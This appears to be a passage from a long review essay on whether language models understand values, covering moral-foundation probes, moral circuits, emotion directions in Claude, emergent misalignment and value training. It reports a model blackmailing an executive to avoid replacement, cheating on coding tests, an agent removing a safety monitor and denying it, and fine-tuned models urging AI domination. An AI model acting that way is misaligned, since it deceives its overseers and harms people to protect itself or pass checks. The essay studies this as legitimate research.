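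One of the paper's own checks shows how serious this could be. Reblitz-Richardson computed a second set of directions from 30 scenarios that people had written and other researchers had validated. The cosine between the two directions for care was 0.19, and no foundation's cosine exceeded 0.21, which when squared gives an overlap of about 4%. Two sets of texts about the same foundation can therefore produce directions that overlap less than a dilemma's direction does with its parts, so the missing 88% may be weak evidence about conflict. The human-written set had only five scenarios per foundation, which makes its directions especially rough.

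Reblitz-Richardson reports no sign that models group the moral foundations as people do. *Tracing Moral Foundations* didn't find the two human groups either when it compared the foundations with one another. It does report a match with human judgements, but that match is between the directions and people's labels for Reddit posts.

The arrangements they did find are quite similar. In all 14 models, the directions for loyalty and authority almost coincided. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity was distant from the others in 12. In Reblitz-Richardson's main model, loyalty and authority were the closest pair, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity were least like the rest. This was true at both a middle layer and the last one.

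The studies used different models and texts, so this arrangement is probably not an accident. It may arise because people's stories about armies, gangs and families often involve loyalty and authority together. The psychologists' two groups are not a firm standard in any case, since they don't appear in every culture.

The studies also agree that pretraining is enough to create the directions. Reblitz-Richardson followed the main model through its early training and found that the mean cosine rose from 0.06 to 0.34 within 5,000 steps and then slowly fell.

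The two studies differ most in how easily they could detect the foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's probes were nearly always right, while the directions in the other study did only a little better than guessing on Reddit posts. But Reblitz-Richardson tested each probe on 16 sentences from the same source as its training examples, and even a perfect score on so few is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. The Reddit posts were a harder and more realistic test, because the people who wrote them weren't trying to illustrate a foundation.

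### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to say how much understanding such findings would amount to. Like other model-based accounts, theirs looks at a system's internal organisation. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects the many forms in which one thing can appear. Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge did this across languages and pictures.
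- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects concepts into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and keeps track of facts that change.
- **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule that generates them, as in the network that learned to add on a circle.

To count as a concept, a feature should respond to a thing in its various forms, and more strongly to that thing than to anything else. Beckmann and Queloz also expect it to help produce the model's answers. The directions for moral foundations partly meet this standard. They respond to texts as different as one-line scenarios and Reddit posts, and adding them changes the model's questionnaire answers. But the feature for assistants suggests that they aren't very specific.

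The best example of a model tracking facts is one trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers could read the state of all 64 squares from its activations with linear probes. The probes worked when they classified pieces by whether they belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether they were black or white. When the researchers edited the activations to change a piece, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

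The moral equivalent might be tracking whether a promise still binds. Researchers could train a probe on stories about various promises, some of which the recipient cancels, then apply it after each sentence of the letters case. The probe's score should rise when you promise to burn the letters and stay high when your friend dies. It should drop if you learn that she changed her mind in her last week. The researchers could then edit the network's activations to reverse the score and see whether the model's advice changes. Neither study of moral foundations did this, since both looked for broad concerns such as loyalty rather than obligations that begin and end.

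A model might well have learned to track promises, since that helps it predict text, but it might not always use what it has learned. The Othello model seemed to rely less on its record of the board and more on simpler cues towards the end of a game. Beckmann and Queloz think language models generally mix sophisticated mechanisms with crude ones in this way, so a model could track a promise properly in one story and react only to the word "promise" in another.

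### The search for a moral circuit

Principled understanding would require a circuit, meaning a small set of components that carry out a definite computation. One simple circuit completes repeated phrases. It uses attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, and "Michael" appears again later. One head has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael", and a later head finds that mark and copies "Jordan" as the predicted next word. The same two steps work for any phrase, even a meaningless one.

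In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) searched 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters for a circuit that produces moral verdicts. They used pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child at the playground" and "mocking a crying child at the playground", followed by "is morally". The model's verdict was the probability it gave to words like "right" and "acceptable" minus the probability it gave to words like "wrong". They then reran the worse phrase with one attention head's output replaced by its output for the better phrase, and recorded how much the verdict changed. After doing this for every head, they picked the ten in each model that stood out most on moral phrases.

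Their most useful test applied these heads to new pairs that weren't about morality. Some were about prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip, and others were about manners, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. Five people who didn't know the study's purpose confirmed which pairs were moral. If the ten heads formed a moral circuit, they should have accounted for a larger share of the effect on moral pairs than on the others. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't.

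Without that word, the heads mattered just as much for winning or losing a raffle, where nobody's conduct is being judged. The models seem to have a general mechanism for telling good from bad, which they also use for morality.

That mechanism contributes to the models' moral preferences. When Liga and colleagues replaced the ten heads' output with its average, the models typically lost about a fifth of their preference for the better phrase in moral pairs. On 400 sentences from a published ethics test, including one in which someone smothers a crying baby, the models lost 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1–3% when the researchers disabled ten random heads. Most of the preference therefore came from elsewhere in the network.

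Nobody has yet found a compact mechanism that computes moral verdicts from the reasons for them, like the one the small network uses to compute sums. Larger models may contain such a mechanism, but outside researchers can't examine the strongest ones because their developers don't publish the weights.

Using one mechanism for theft and bad manners isn't in itself a sign of poor understanding. Haidt and some other psychologists think that people also judge morality with a general capacity for evaluating conduct. What the mechanism responds to matters more. The ten heads draw on the words that differ between the two phrases, the rest of the phrase, and the word "morally". A mechanism that used all of these might still only add up pleasant and unpleasant words. "Mocking" is unpleasant almost anywhere, so this mechanism would handle the crying child correctly, but it would have more trouble with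 the friend who blackmails you into a promise without using any threatening words.

The models showed some sensitivity to what makes a matter moral. Their answers often gave more weight to harm to other people than to the same harm to oneself.

### Concepts that go unused and verdicts that only sound different

Beckmann and Queloz discuss a comparison with climate models. A suitable classifier could find jet streams in a climate model's numbers even if no variable in the program stands for a jet stream, but nobody would say the program understands jet streams. Likewise, a probe for fairness could succeed because the information is somewhere in the activations, even if the model doesn't use it.

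For example, in experiments by Liga and colleagues, a classifier could tell from the output of the ten important heads whether a phrase concerned morality, manners or some other standard, with 83% accuracy compared with 20% by guessing. But those heads worked the same way for all the standards, and the classifier did just as well with ten heads chosen at random. In eight of the models, the researchers also removed a direction associated with moral words. This usually weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%, so the models were using the information, but only a little.

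Sparse autoencoders gave more misleading results. Liga and colleagues found features that responded to moral sentences and not to neutral ones, the test several earlier studies had used to identify "moral" features. Most of these features were responding to the word "morally". They were nearly as active for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as for a phrase about real wrongdoing, and much less active for the wrongdoing when the prompt omitted "morally".

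Steering with a direction can change a model's output, but the effect may be superficial. Liga and colleagues computed one direction from the better and worse versions of non-moral pairs and added it to the activations. This made all 14 models' verdicts more favourable on both versions of a pair, whether or not the pair was moral. Steering of this kind makes a model's output more favourable to both comforting the child and mocking him, which changes its choice of words more than its judgement. Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding a foundation's direction shifts a model's text towards that foundation, but didn't check whether a random direction would have a similar effect.

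Researchers could learn more by combining steering with minimal pairs. Suppose they strengthen a direction for promises while a model advises you about the letters. If the direction represents the promise as a reason, the model should advise more strongly against handing the letters over when the promise still stands, but not when your friend has cancelled it. If the advice shifts equally in both cases, the direction is probably pushing the model towards a verdict.

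A human-like arrangement of concepts would be weaker evidence than either result. A model that learns to predict people's writing will tend to put loyalty near authority if people write about them together, even if it can't tell a loyal act from a servile one. A better test of whether the model understands loyalty is whether its judgement changes when an officer orders his men to cover up a crime. A model with a very strange arrangement of concepts could pass that test.

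## Emotion concepts inside language models

Emotion is part of how people judge. Someone who is angry at the teacher for humiliating the boy with the stammer notices the boy's face, remembers the scene and wants to step in. If grasping a value requires something with these effects, whether or not anyone feels it, we need to know whether language models have it. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers looked for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then used steering to find out what those representations do.

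### 171 emotions from short stories

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "desperate" and "vindictive". For each word, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They told Claude not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so it had to convey desperation, for example, through what a character did, said and thought. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. From each emotion's average they subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left one direction per emotion. They also removed patterns common in unemotional dialogues.

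A direction found this way might respond only to emotional vocabulary. To check, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses, and changed only the number of milligrams. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, reports that as the dose rose, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more Tylenol. The "terrified" direction was more active when this user had taken 8,000 mg than 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers, which had combined the number with the rest of the message. The user was equally cheerful both times, so the direction was responding to the danger, not the user's mood. It may be hard to tell whether such a direction represents terror or just danger.

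The directions are arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions. They differ most in how pleasant the emotion is and next in how intense it is, and these two measures correlated with people's ratings at 0.81 and 0.66. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a similar arrangement in a Google model that had only had pretraining, with a correlation of 0.72 for pleasantness. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations for pleasantness of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two small models, although its results for intensity depended heavily on which model had written the stories. Hollowell also found much of the arrangement in the numbers the model assigns to single words before any layer has combined them. So the arrangement mostly shows that models have learned how people use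 emotion words. The steering experiments are better evidence that the directions have an effect.

### Preferences, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude every pair of activities from a list of 64, in both orders, and had it choose one from each. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" direction was more active as Claude read their names (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" direction was more active (−0.74).

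The researchers then steered Claude while it read the names of half the activities. Steering toward "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering toward "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points, or about 15% of the time after losing 303. Of the 35 emotions they tried, those most closely correlated with preference also tended to change it most.

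This could mean that steering made Claude like the same activity more, or that it made the activity itself seem nicer, as if the words had described something else. In experiments by Liga and colleagues, steering made it sound more acceptable to comfort a crying child and also to mock one.

Steering had more specific effects in a test of misconduct. Claude played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it. It also learned that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair. The table shows how often Claude blackmailed Kyle. Each row is a separate experiment, with a steering strength of 5% of an activation's usual size.

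| Steering | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |

The researchers used an early version of the model because the final version readily recognised the scenario as a test and so did not blackmail anyone in it.

Steering Claude towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Moderate anger made blackmail more common. Under strong anger, Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage over Kyle. With less nervousness, Claude blackmailed more often and expressed fewer moral doubts. You would expect these emotions to affect a person, or a character in a novel, in roughly the same ways.

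In another experiment, Claude had to write code that would pass a set of tests, but could only pass them all by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with strong steering towards it. Some of the reasoning that led to cheating read as calm and methodical. An emotion concept can therefore affect what a model does without appearing in its explanation. The same thing happened when other researchers planted a representation of pain.

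### What Anthropic means by functional emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that it expresses itself and behaves like a person under the influence of an emotion, and that abstract representations of emotion concepts produce this behaviour. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares this to the way we talk about a laptop's memory, which stores and retrieves information without any experience of remembering. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't imply that Claude subjectively experiences emotion.

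The same directions are also active for the user's emotions and those of characters in stories, so they aren't specific to Claude. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's feelings affect the performance.

The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and didn't find one. The directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the words Claude is reading or about to write. If Claude writes a sad story during a cheerful conversation, they track the character's emotions. The researchers also trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers hid their emotions or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but the ordinary documents it scored highest contained little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They think either that any lasting state takes a form their probes can't detect,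 or that the model reconstructs it from earlier text when needed.

### Goldenberg and Gross's objection

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that emotions have two functions and that the study gives only mixed evidence for either. One function is to help us interpret situations, and Claude does something like this when it distinguishes a safe dose from a dangerous one. But they object that a single consistent direction for fear looks more like the meaning of a word than an emotion, because brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions. This objection is not very strong, because averaging 1,200 stories will produce one direction for fear however much the individual cases vary.

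Goldenberg and Gross also object, more seriously, that Claude's emotion representations affect its output as any other part of the context does, without reorganising how it processes what comes next. Fear, by contrast, narrows a person's attention, speeds up their decisions and prepares them to flee, and these changes last for a while before fading. In their view, an emotion doesn't require a body or conscious feeling, and even a group can have a collective fear if its attention narrows and it makes decisions faster.

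They say the rise in blackmail to 72% came from raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. The researchers did these separately, but the mistake doesn't affect the argument.

Their claim that the model doesn't shift its motivation seems too strong. They ask for evidence of changes in attention, speed, and the type and likelihood of responses, and a large rise in blackmail is a change of the last kind. They could reply that any persuasive sentence in the prompt might have the same effect, which is why changes in attention and speed also matter.

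### Could attention to earlier text do the same work?

Goldenberg and Gross say that each pass through the network has a fixed structure. This is true of its layers and weights, but the attention heads recompute, for every token, how much to draw on each earlier one. So what a model attends to could change with emotion even though its layers and weights don't, and a person's brain wiring doesn't change much during a moment of fear either.

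Some evidence suggests that attention changes with the emotional tone of a text. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) predicted a passage's emotional tone from attention patterns alone with 86% accuracy. Attention was more tightly focused for sad passages and more spread out for excited ones. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 48% of factual questions about neutral passages but 31% of those about angry ones. However, the passages differed in more than their emotion. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a model writing a reply gave emotional words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as the other words, perhaps because the emotional words were the most informative.

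Attention could also make up for a model's lack of a lasting state. For every token it reads, a model stores numbers, called keys and values, that it can use when processing later tokens. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) argues that these stored numbers serve as the model's internal state. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, could still detect a message's emotional tone in a model's activations hundreds of tokens after the message.

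Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of how this might work. A user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in the same words. Activity in the model's later layers still differed between the two versions while it read about the party, and the "happy" direction was much more active before the reply if the marriage was going well. But this difference need not be a mood, because the marriage is relevant to the party and a friend in any mood would take it into account. A mood also affects how people deal with things unrelated to its cause.

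To find out whether emotion concepts do this in a model, researchers could run an experiment like the following:

1. Steer the model towards "afraid" while it reads a dull page about office furniture, and then stop.
2. Ask it to review a contract that has one risky clause among many routine ones.
3. Measure how much attention the risky clause gets, how much the model writes before deciding, and whether it advises against signing.
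4. Repeat this with random directions and with an unemotional concept such as "medicine", using changes of the same size.
5. Repeat it again, but block attention to the furniture page during the review.

The third step measures speed by the length of the written reasoning, because a model does about the same amount of computation for every token. If fear made the model focus on the risky clause, decide sooner and advise more caution, and the effect faded as the task went on, Goldenberg and Gross should accept that the model has something close to functional fear. If its vocabulary became more fearful but nothing else changed, they would be right about what the directions are. The fifth step would show whether the effect depends on the model looking back at the furniture page.

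The fourth step is necessary because any large change to a network's activations can disrupt it. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed emotion directions from two small models that were classifying tweets as positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than it did after random changes of similar size. On sentences from film reviews, the extra losses were under one point and not statistically significant.

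### Emotion without character

For Aristotle, a good person feels the right things, towards the right people and at the right times, because of a settled disposition. Two people might both return a lost wallet, but one does it gladly while the other has to fight the temptation to keep it. Aristotle would say that only the first is virtuous. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts that Claude has functional emotions but argues that they don't add up to a character, which would require three more things:

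- **Stakes of its own.** Something must matter to whether the system can keep going, as a battery matters to a robot. A prompt that describes a flat battery isn't enough, because the system can ignore it.
- **A history.** Past events must change how the system responds, and not just sit in a log that it can look up.
- **A model of itself.** This must connect the history to values that last from one situation to the next.

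A model can express gratitude warmly, but Zare thinks it generally lacks the lasting feeling of indebtedness that comes from remembering what someone did for it.

The blackmail results don't show that Claude lacks a character, though they might seem to support Zare. A small push was enough to raise its blackmail rate from 22% to 72% or lower it to zero, but drugs can also change how people with a character behave. A model's weights also preserve its dispositions between conversations, even if it remembers nothing. Zare agrees that training changes a model's dispositions, but doubts that good behaviour in tests shows those dispositions would survive a change of incentives.

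Zare suggests comparing an agent that has a real computing limit with one that only reads about such a limit. Sofroniew and colleagues saw the "desperate" direction become more active when Claude noted during a long coding task that it had used 501,000 tokens. They didn't test whether a real limit would affect Claude's planning differently from an imaginary one.

Most of this argument is about whether a system reliably cares about the right things, not whether it understands them. The exception is practical wisdom, which for Aristotle includes seeing what matters in a situation. Zare points out that two agents with the same dispositions can act differently because one reads the situation better. A model might read a situation well without stakes or a history of its own.

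### Emotions learned from people

The model Hollowell studied had no training as an assistant, so its emotion concepts came from pretraining, mostly on text that people wrote. This makes the way a language model comes to understand values partly human in content, even if its mechanism is not. The small network developed its method of adding on a circle without copying anyone's, but a language model learns what frightens or angers people largely from text they wrote.

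Rodogno thinks that grasping wrongness requires knowing when emotions such as anger are warranted. One test provides partial evidence that Claude can do this. A user asked how to get more money from young, low-income players of a game with chance-based features. The "angry" direction was active while Claude considered the harm this would do, although nobody in the conversation had expressed anger. Claude may have been representing that anger was warranted, or only that people tend to get angry about such things. Neither would satisfy Véliz, who requires the system to have felt something.

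Emotion concepts can also make a model's judgement worse. One user was frightened because they believed their paintings predicted disasters. Claude normally expressed polite doubt, but when the researchers steered it strongly towards "loving", it favoured kindness over honesty, as people sometimes do, and called the paintings a "profound gift".

Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test whether Claude needs its emotion concepts to understand a value. A researcher could remove the directions for anger, shame and sympathy, then ask about the teacher and the boy with the stammer, leaving out the boy's tears. If the model could still explain why the teacher was cruel and tell cruelty from a clumsy attempt to help, it would not need those directions to understand this case. If it now recognised the cruelty only when the story mentioned tears, the removed directions would have been helping it recognise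 cruelty, partly as emotion helps people.

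## Whether understanding a value shows in conduct

Suppose a hotel uses a language model to answer guests' messages. One guest asks why honesty matters, and the model explains that a lie stops people from making their own decisions, because someone else has chosen what they will believe. The hotel has asked the model to fill rooms tonight, so an hour later it tells another guest that only one room is left, although forty are empty.

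Philosophers have argued for decades about whether someone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. Internalists think such a judgment always comes with at least some motivation. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as sympathy or a wish to be good, so someone could judge rightly and not care at all. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and externalists such as David Brink argue that we can easily imagine one. Richard Hare, an internalist, thought that an amoralist who calls lying "wrong" means only that other people call it wrong. Levy suspects something similar of psychopaths.

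In the 1990s Michael Smith defended a weaker internalism, on which someone who judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it unless she is being irrational, for example because she is too depressed to act on her own judgement. His main evidence was that motivation tends to follow changes of mind. If you are a decent person and a friend persuades you that you ought to vote for a different party, you will usually come to want to. Externalists explain this by saying that decent people have a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith objected that a good person who keeps a promise to a dying friend cares about the friend, not just about doing whatever is right. An externalist can answer that she probably cares about both.

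A strict internalist would say that the hotel's model never judged lying to be wrong and had only described how people use the word. An externalist could say that it understands honesty but doesn't care about it. On Smith's view, we would have to find out whether anything in the model counted against the lie. A tester could offer it an honest way to fill the rooms just as quickly, such as a discount, and see whether it prefers that. As in the voting example, she could also persuade the model that hotels shouldn't use fake countdown timers, then ask it to write a web page later in the same conversation.

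These readings all assume the model knew it was lying. Perhaps it treated "only one room left" as a stock phrase from hotel advertising, which would be a failure of understanding. If the model recognised the lie and told it anyway, its understanding may be fine.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Writers on AI safety have had much the same argument, usually without the philosophers' terms. In 2013 some critics thought that fears about powerful AI were confused, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know that people who ask for happiness don't want to be drugged. Rob Bensinger replied in a post called *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He agreed that the AI would know this, but argued that it would still act on the goals its programmers had given it, and that what they had really meant would just be one more fact about the world. He added that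 the programmers couldn't simply tell it to do what they meant, because they would have to build in its goals before it was intelligent enough to understand the instruction.

Ten years later, Matthew Barnett argued that part of this problem had turned out easier than expected. He thought Bensinger's colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be very hard to build anything that could tell good outcomes from bad ones as people do. GPT-4 could do this about as well as most people in ordinary situations, and engineers could consult it. Barnett said he wasn't accusing the institute of predicting that AI would never understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about them.

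Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, answered that he had always expected AI to learn to predict what people value. He thought the hard part was getting those values into an AI's preferences. Another worry was that a judge who does well on ordinary cases might still give high marks to a terrible outcome nobody had thought of, and a powerful system searching for high marks might find it.

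Yudkowsky is right that knowledge doesn't guarantee motivation. But Barnett's point weakens the part of Bensinger's argument that depended on timing, because language models learn a great deal about values in pretraining, before anyone tries to give them goals. Developers can now refer to honesty in post-training and rely on the model to have some idea of what they mean.

### Values in 300,000 conversations

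In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 anonymised conversations between Claude and its users from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgement as well as facts. A Claude model then listed the values that Claude's replies expressed, and the researchers sorted these into 3,307 distinct values.

The most common values Claude expressed were helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. Others depended on the subject. Claude often appealed to healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, and to historical accuracy when they asked about controversial events. It strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6%, and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as "dominance" and "amorality", probably because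 users had found a way around its safeguards.

Nobody designed the study's conversations as tests, which is an advantage. But Claude did most of the labelling, and it may have been inclined to find the values that Anthropic had trained it to express. Writing a considerate reply is also a very easy form of conduct. In most of these conversations Claude had nothing to gain by being dishonest, so they resemble the hotel model's talk with the first guest more than its talk with the second. The 3% in which Claude resisted are more informative because going along with the user would have been easier, although post-training also rewards some kinds of refusal.

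### Saying one thing and doing another

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025), Hua Shen and colleagues compared models' stated values with their choices. They asked models how far they agreed with 56 values in various countries and on various topics, then had them choose between an action that fitted each value and one that went against it. The choices often didn't match the stated values. But picking an action from a list is still a kind of statement, so the experiment may have compared two ways of asking the same question. The experiment that asked students with psychopathic traits what they would do has the same weakness.

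Tests in which a model can send emails come closer to measuring conduct. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, quote the reasoning of models that chose to blackmail Kyle, the executive who was about to replace them. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and argued that its goal of serving American interests was more important. It noticed that the act was blackmail and, unlike Dishaw's hedge fund manager, treated this as a consideration, at least in writing.

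Judging by its reasoning, this model seems to have weighed its reasons badly, though an externalist might call it an amoralist. It accepted that blackmail was questionable but gave far too much weight to its assigned goal, much as Anna gave too much weight to her family's fear when she lied to them. The written reasoning may also be inaccurate, like Claude's account of carrying the 1. In that case, we can't tell whether the objection to blackmail had any influence.

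The newer Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone or took the other harmful options in these tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this doesn't rule out harmful conduct in situations they haven't tried. Failures also happen outside such tests. According to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

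### From insecure code to hired killers

Training a model to misbehave in one kind of situation can make it misbehave in others, which shouldn't happen if its good conduct came from a separate rule for each kind. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They gave GPT-4o extra training (fine-tuning) on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as they had expected. But it also said that AI should enslave humanity when someone asked for its philosophical thoughts, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who said she had had enough of her husband.

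Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time and the original model never did. The later GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time, and weaker models hardly ever. The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on a larger set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

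The controls help to show what caused the change:

- Models that trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough.
- Models that trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but showed much less of the wider change.
- Models that trained on the same insecure code, after a user had asked for it for a purpose such as a security class, did not show the wider change either.

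The last control differs from the original experiment only in what the user requests, so Betley and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the apparent intention behind the replies. Someone who understands honesty would also distinguish the two cases, because flawed code doesn't deceive a teacher who asked for it.

Training data other than code can have the same effect. In another experiment, a model instructed to be "evil and misaligned" continued lists of numbers, often adding numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Betley and colleagues removed the instructions and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the lists, which led to misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same format as the training data. Other researchers got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice, or careless advice about extreme sports. The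 effect even appeared in a model with no post-training, so it doesn't depend on a developer having first taught the model to be good.

### A grasp of good and bad, or a stock villain?

One explanation is that the network has something like a general scale from good to bad, and training it on one bad thing moves it down that scale. This would fit the mechanism Liga and colleagues found, which the models used for morality, manners and raffles alike. Another explanation is that pretraining has taught the model many characters, and it treats insecure code as evidence that it is playing a bad one.

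The second explanation has more direct support. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four models before and after such training. After training, features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm were stronger, and features for the assistant's identity were weaker. Steering with single features made up to 62% of a well-behaved model's answers misaligned, and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with the same features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

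Nadaf looked for such a character before any bad training had taken place. Nadaf ran the same answer through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, after a prompt that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or careful. Only the description changed, so any difference in activations had to come from it. The differences lay in much the same directions for all four subjects tested, which included medicine and code. Removing those directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the model without that fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

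Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been nothing to spread. Nadaf's results also fit poorly with the idea that models respond to intention. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and the one trained on the same code presented as being for a class did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. If models responded to intention, the second model should have given fewer misaligned answers than the first. Perhaps only larger models distinguish the two cases.

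Other work suggests that "villain" is too simple a description. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that the spread could be predicted from the original model's activations. The less a question's activations resembled those for the training data, the less the training affected the answer, in all twelve settings tested. This is some evidence against a villain, who ought to behave badly on every subject, though a character could also appear more readily on questions similar to the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes models whose answers became less stable even when they were told to play one particular character. Some of what looks like a new character may therefore be damage to the model's ability to keep to any character.

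Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad behaviour and then asked the resulting models about themselves. Some of the models that did harm described themselves as misaligned, while others identified as well-behaved AI systems. The second group shows the clearest gap between self-description and conduct in any of these experiments, but the gap has several possible causes. For example, a model might have taken on a deceitful character that claims to be good, or it might be repeating a description of itself from earlier training.

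A better way to separate the two explanations would be to ask the model about wrongs that villains in stories seldom commit, such as taking credit for a junior colleague's idea or letting a friend pay every time. If training on insecure code made these as likely as plans to rule the world, the model would have moved down something like a general scale from good to bad. If the training mostly made crimes like world domination more likely, the model would have learned to play a villain. The usual eight questions don't test this very well, because one of them is about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

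Neither result would show that the misaligned model had stopped understanding values. Reliably giving bad medical advice requires some ability to tell it from good advice. Training on six thousand examples changed what GPT-4o did, but it is very unlikely to have erased what the model had learned about murder from trillions of tokens. An externalist would expect understanding to survive such a change. A strict internalist has to say that the model either lost its moral judgements along with its good behaviour or never had any.

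### Teaching models the reasons

Developers have a practical interest in whether training models on reasons improves their conduct. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and organised it around five values, including honesty and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand human values to judge well "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) adds that OpenAI is exploring new ways to train models on these values and that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the five values are still rules for action, whereas Anthropic's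 constitution for Claude emphasises character. He also thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers. If he is right, they are poor teaching material, because a model could get them right for almost any reason.

*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's main published experiment. The researchers mixed a small number of realistic conversations into a model's ordinary post-training and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The model beat an otherwise similar one on 44 of 53 other tests. Rewarding the traits only in conversations about health also reduced deception and cheating elsewhere, which is roughly the reverse of emergent misalignment. In *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026), Samyani and Jozdien report that they reproduced the main results on one open model but got much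 weaker results on others. Neither study compares reasons with examples, because the rewards went to whole replies.

Kutasov and colleagues made something closer to that comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in 22% of runs on three tests, which offered it chances to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 very similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated replies in which the AI behaved well and discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, and training on these cut the rate to about 3%.

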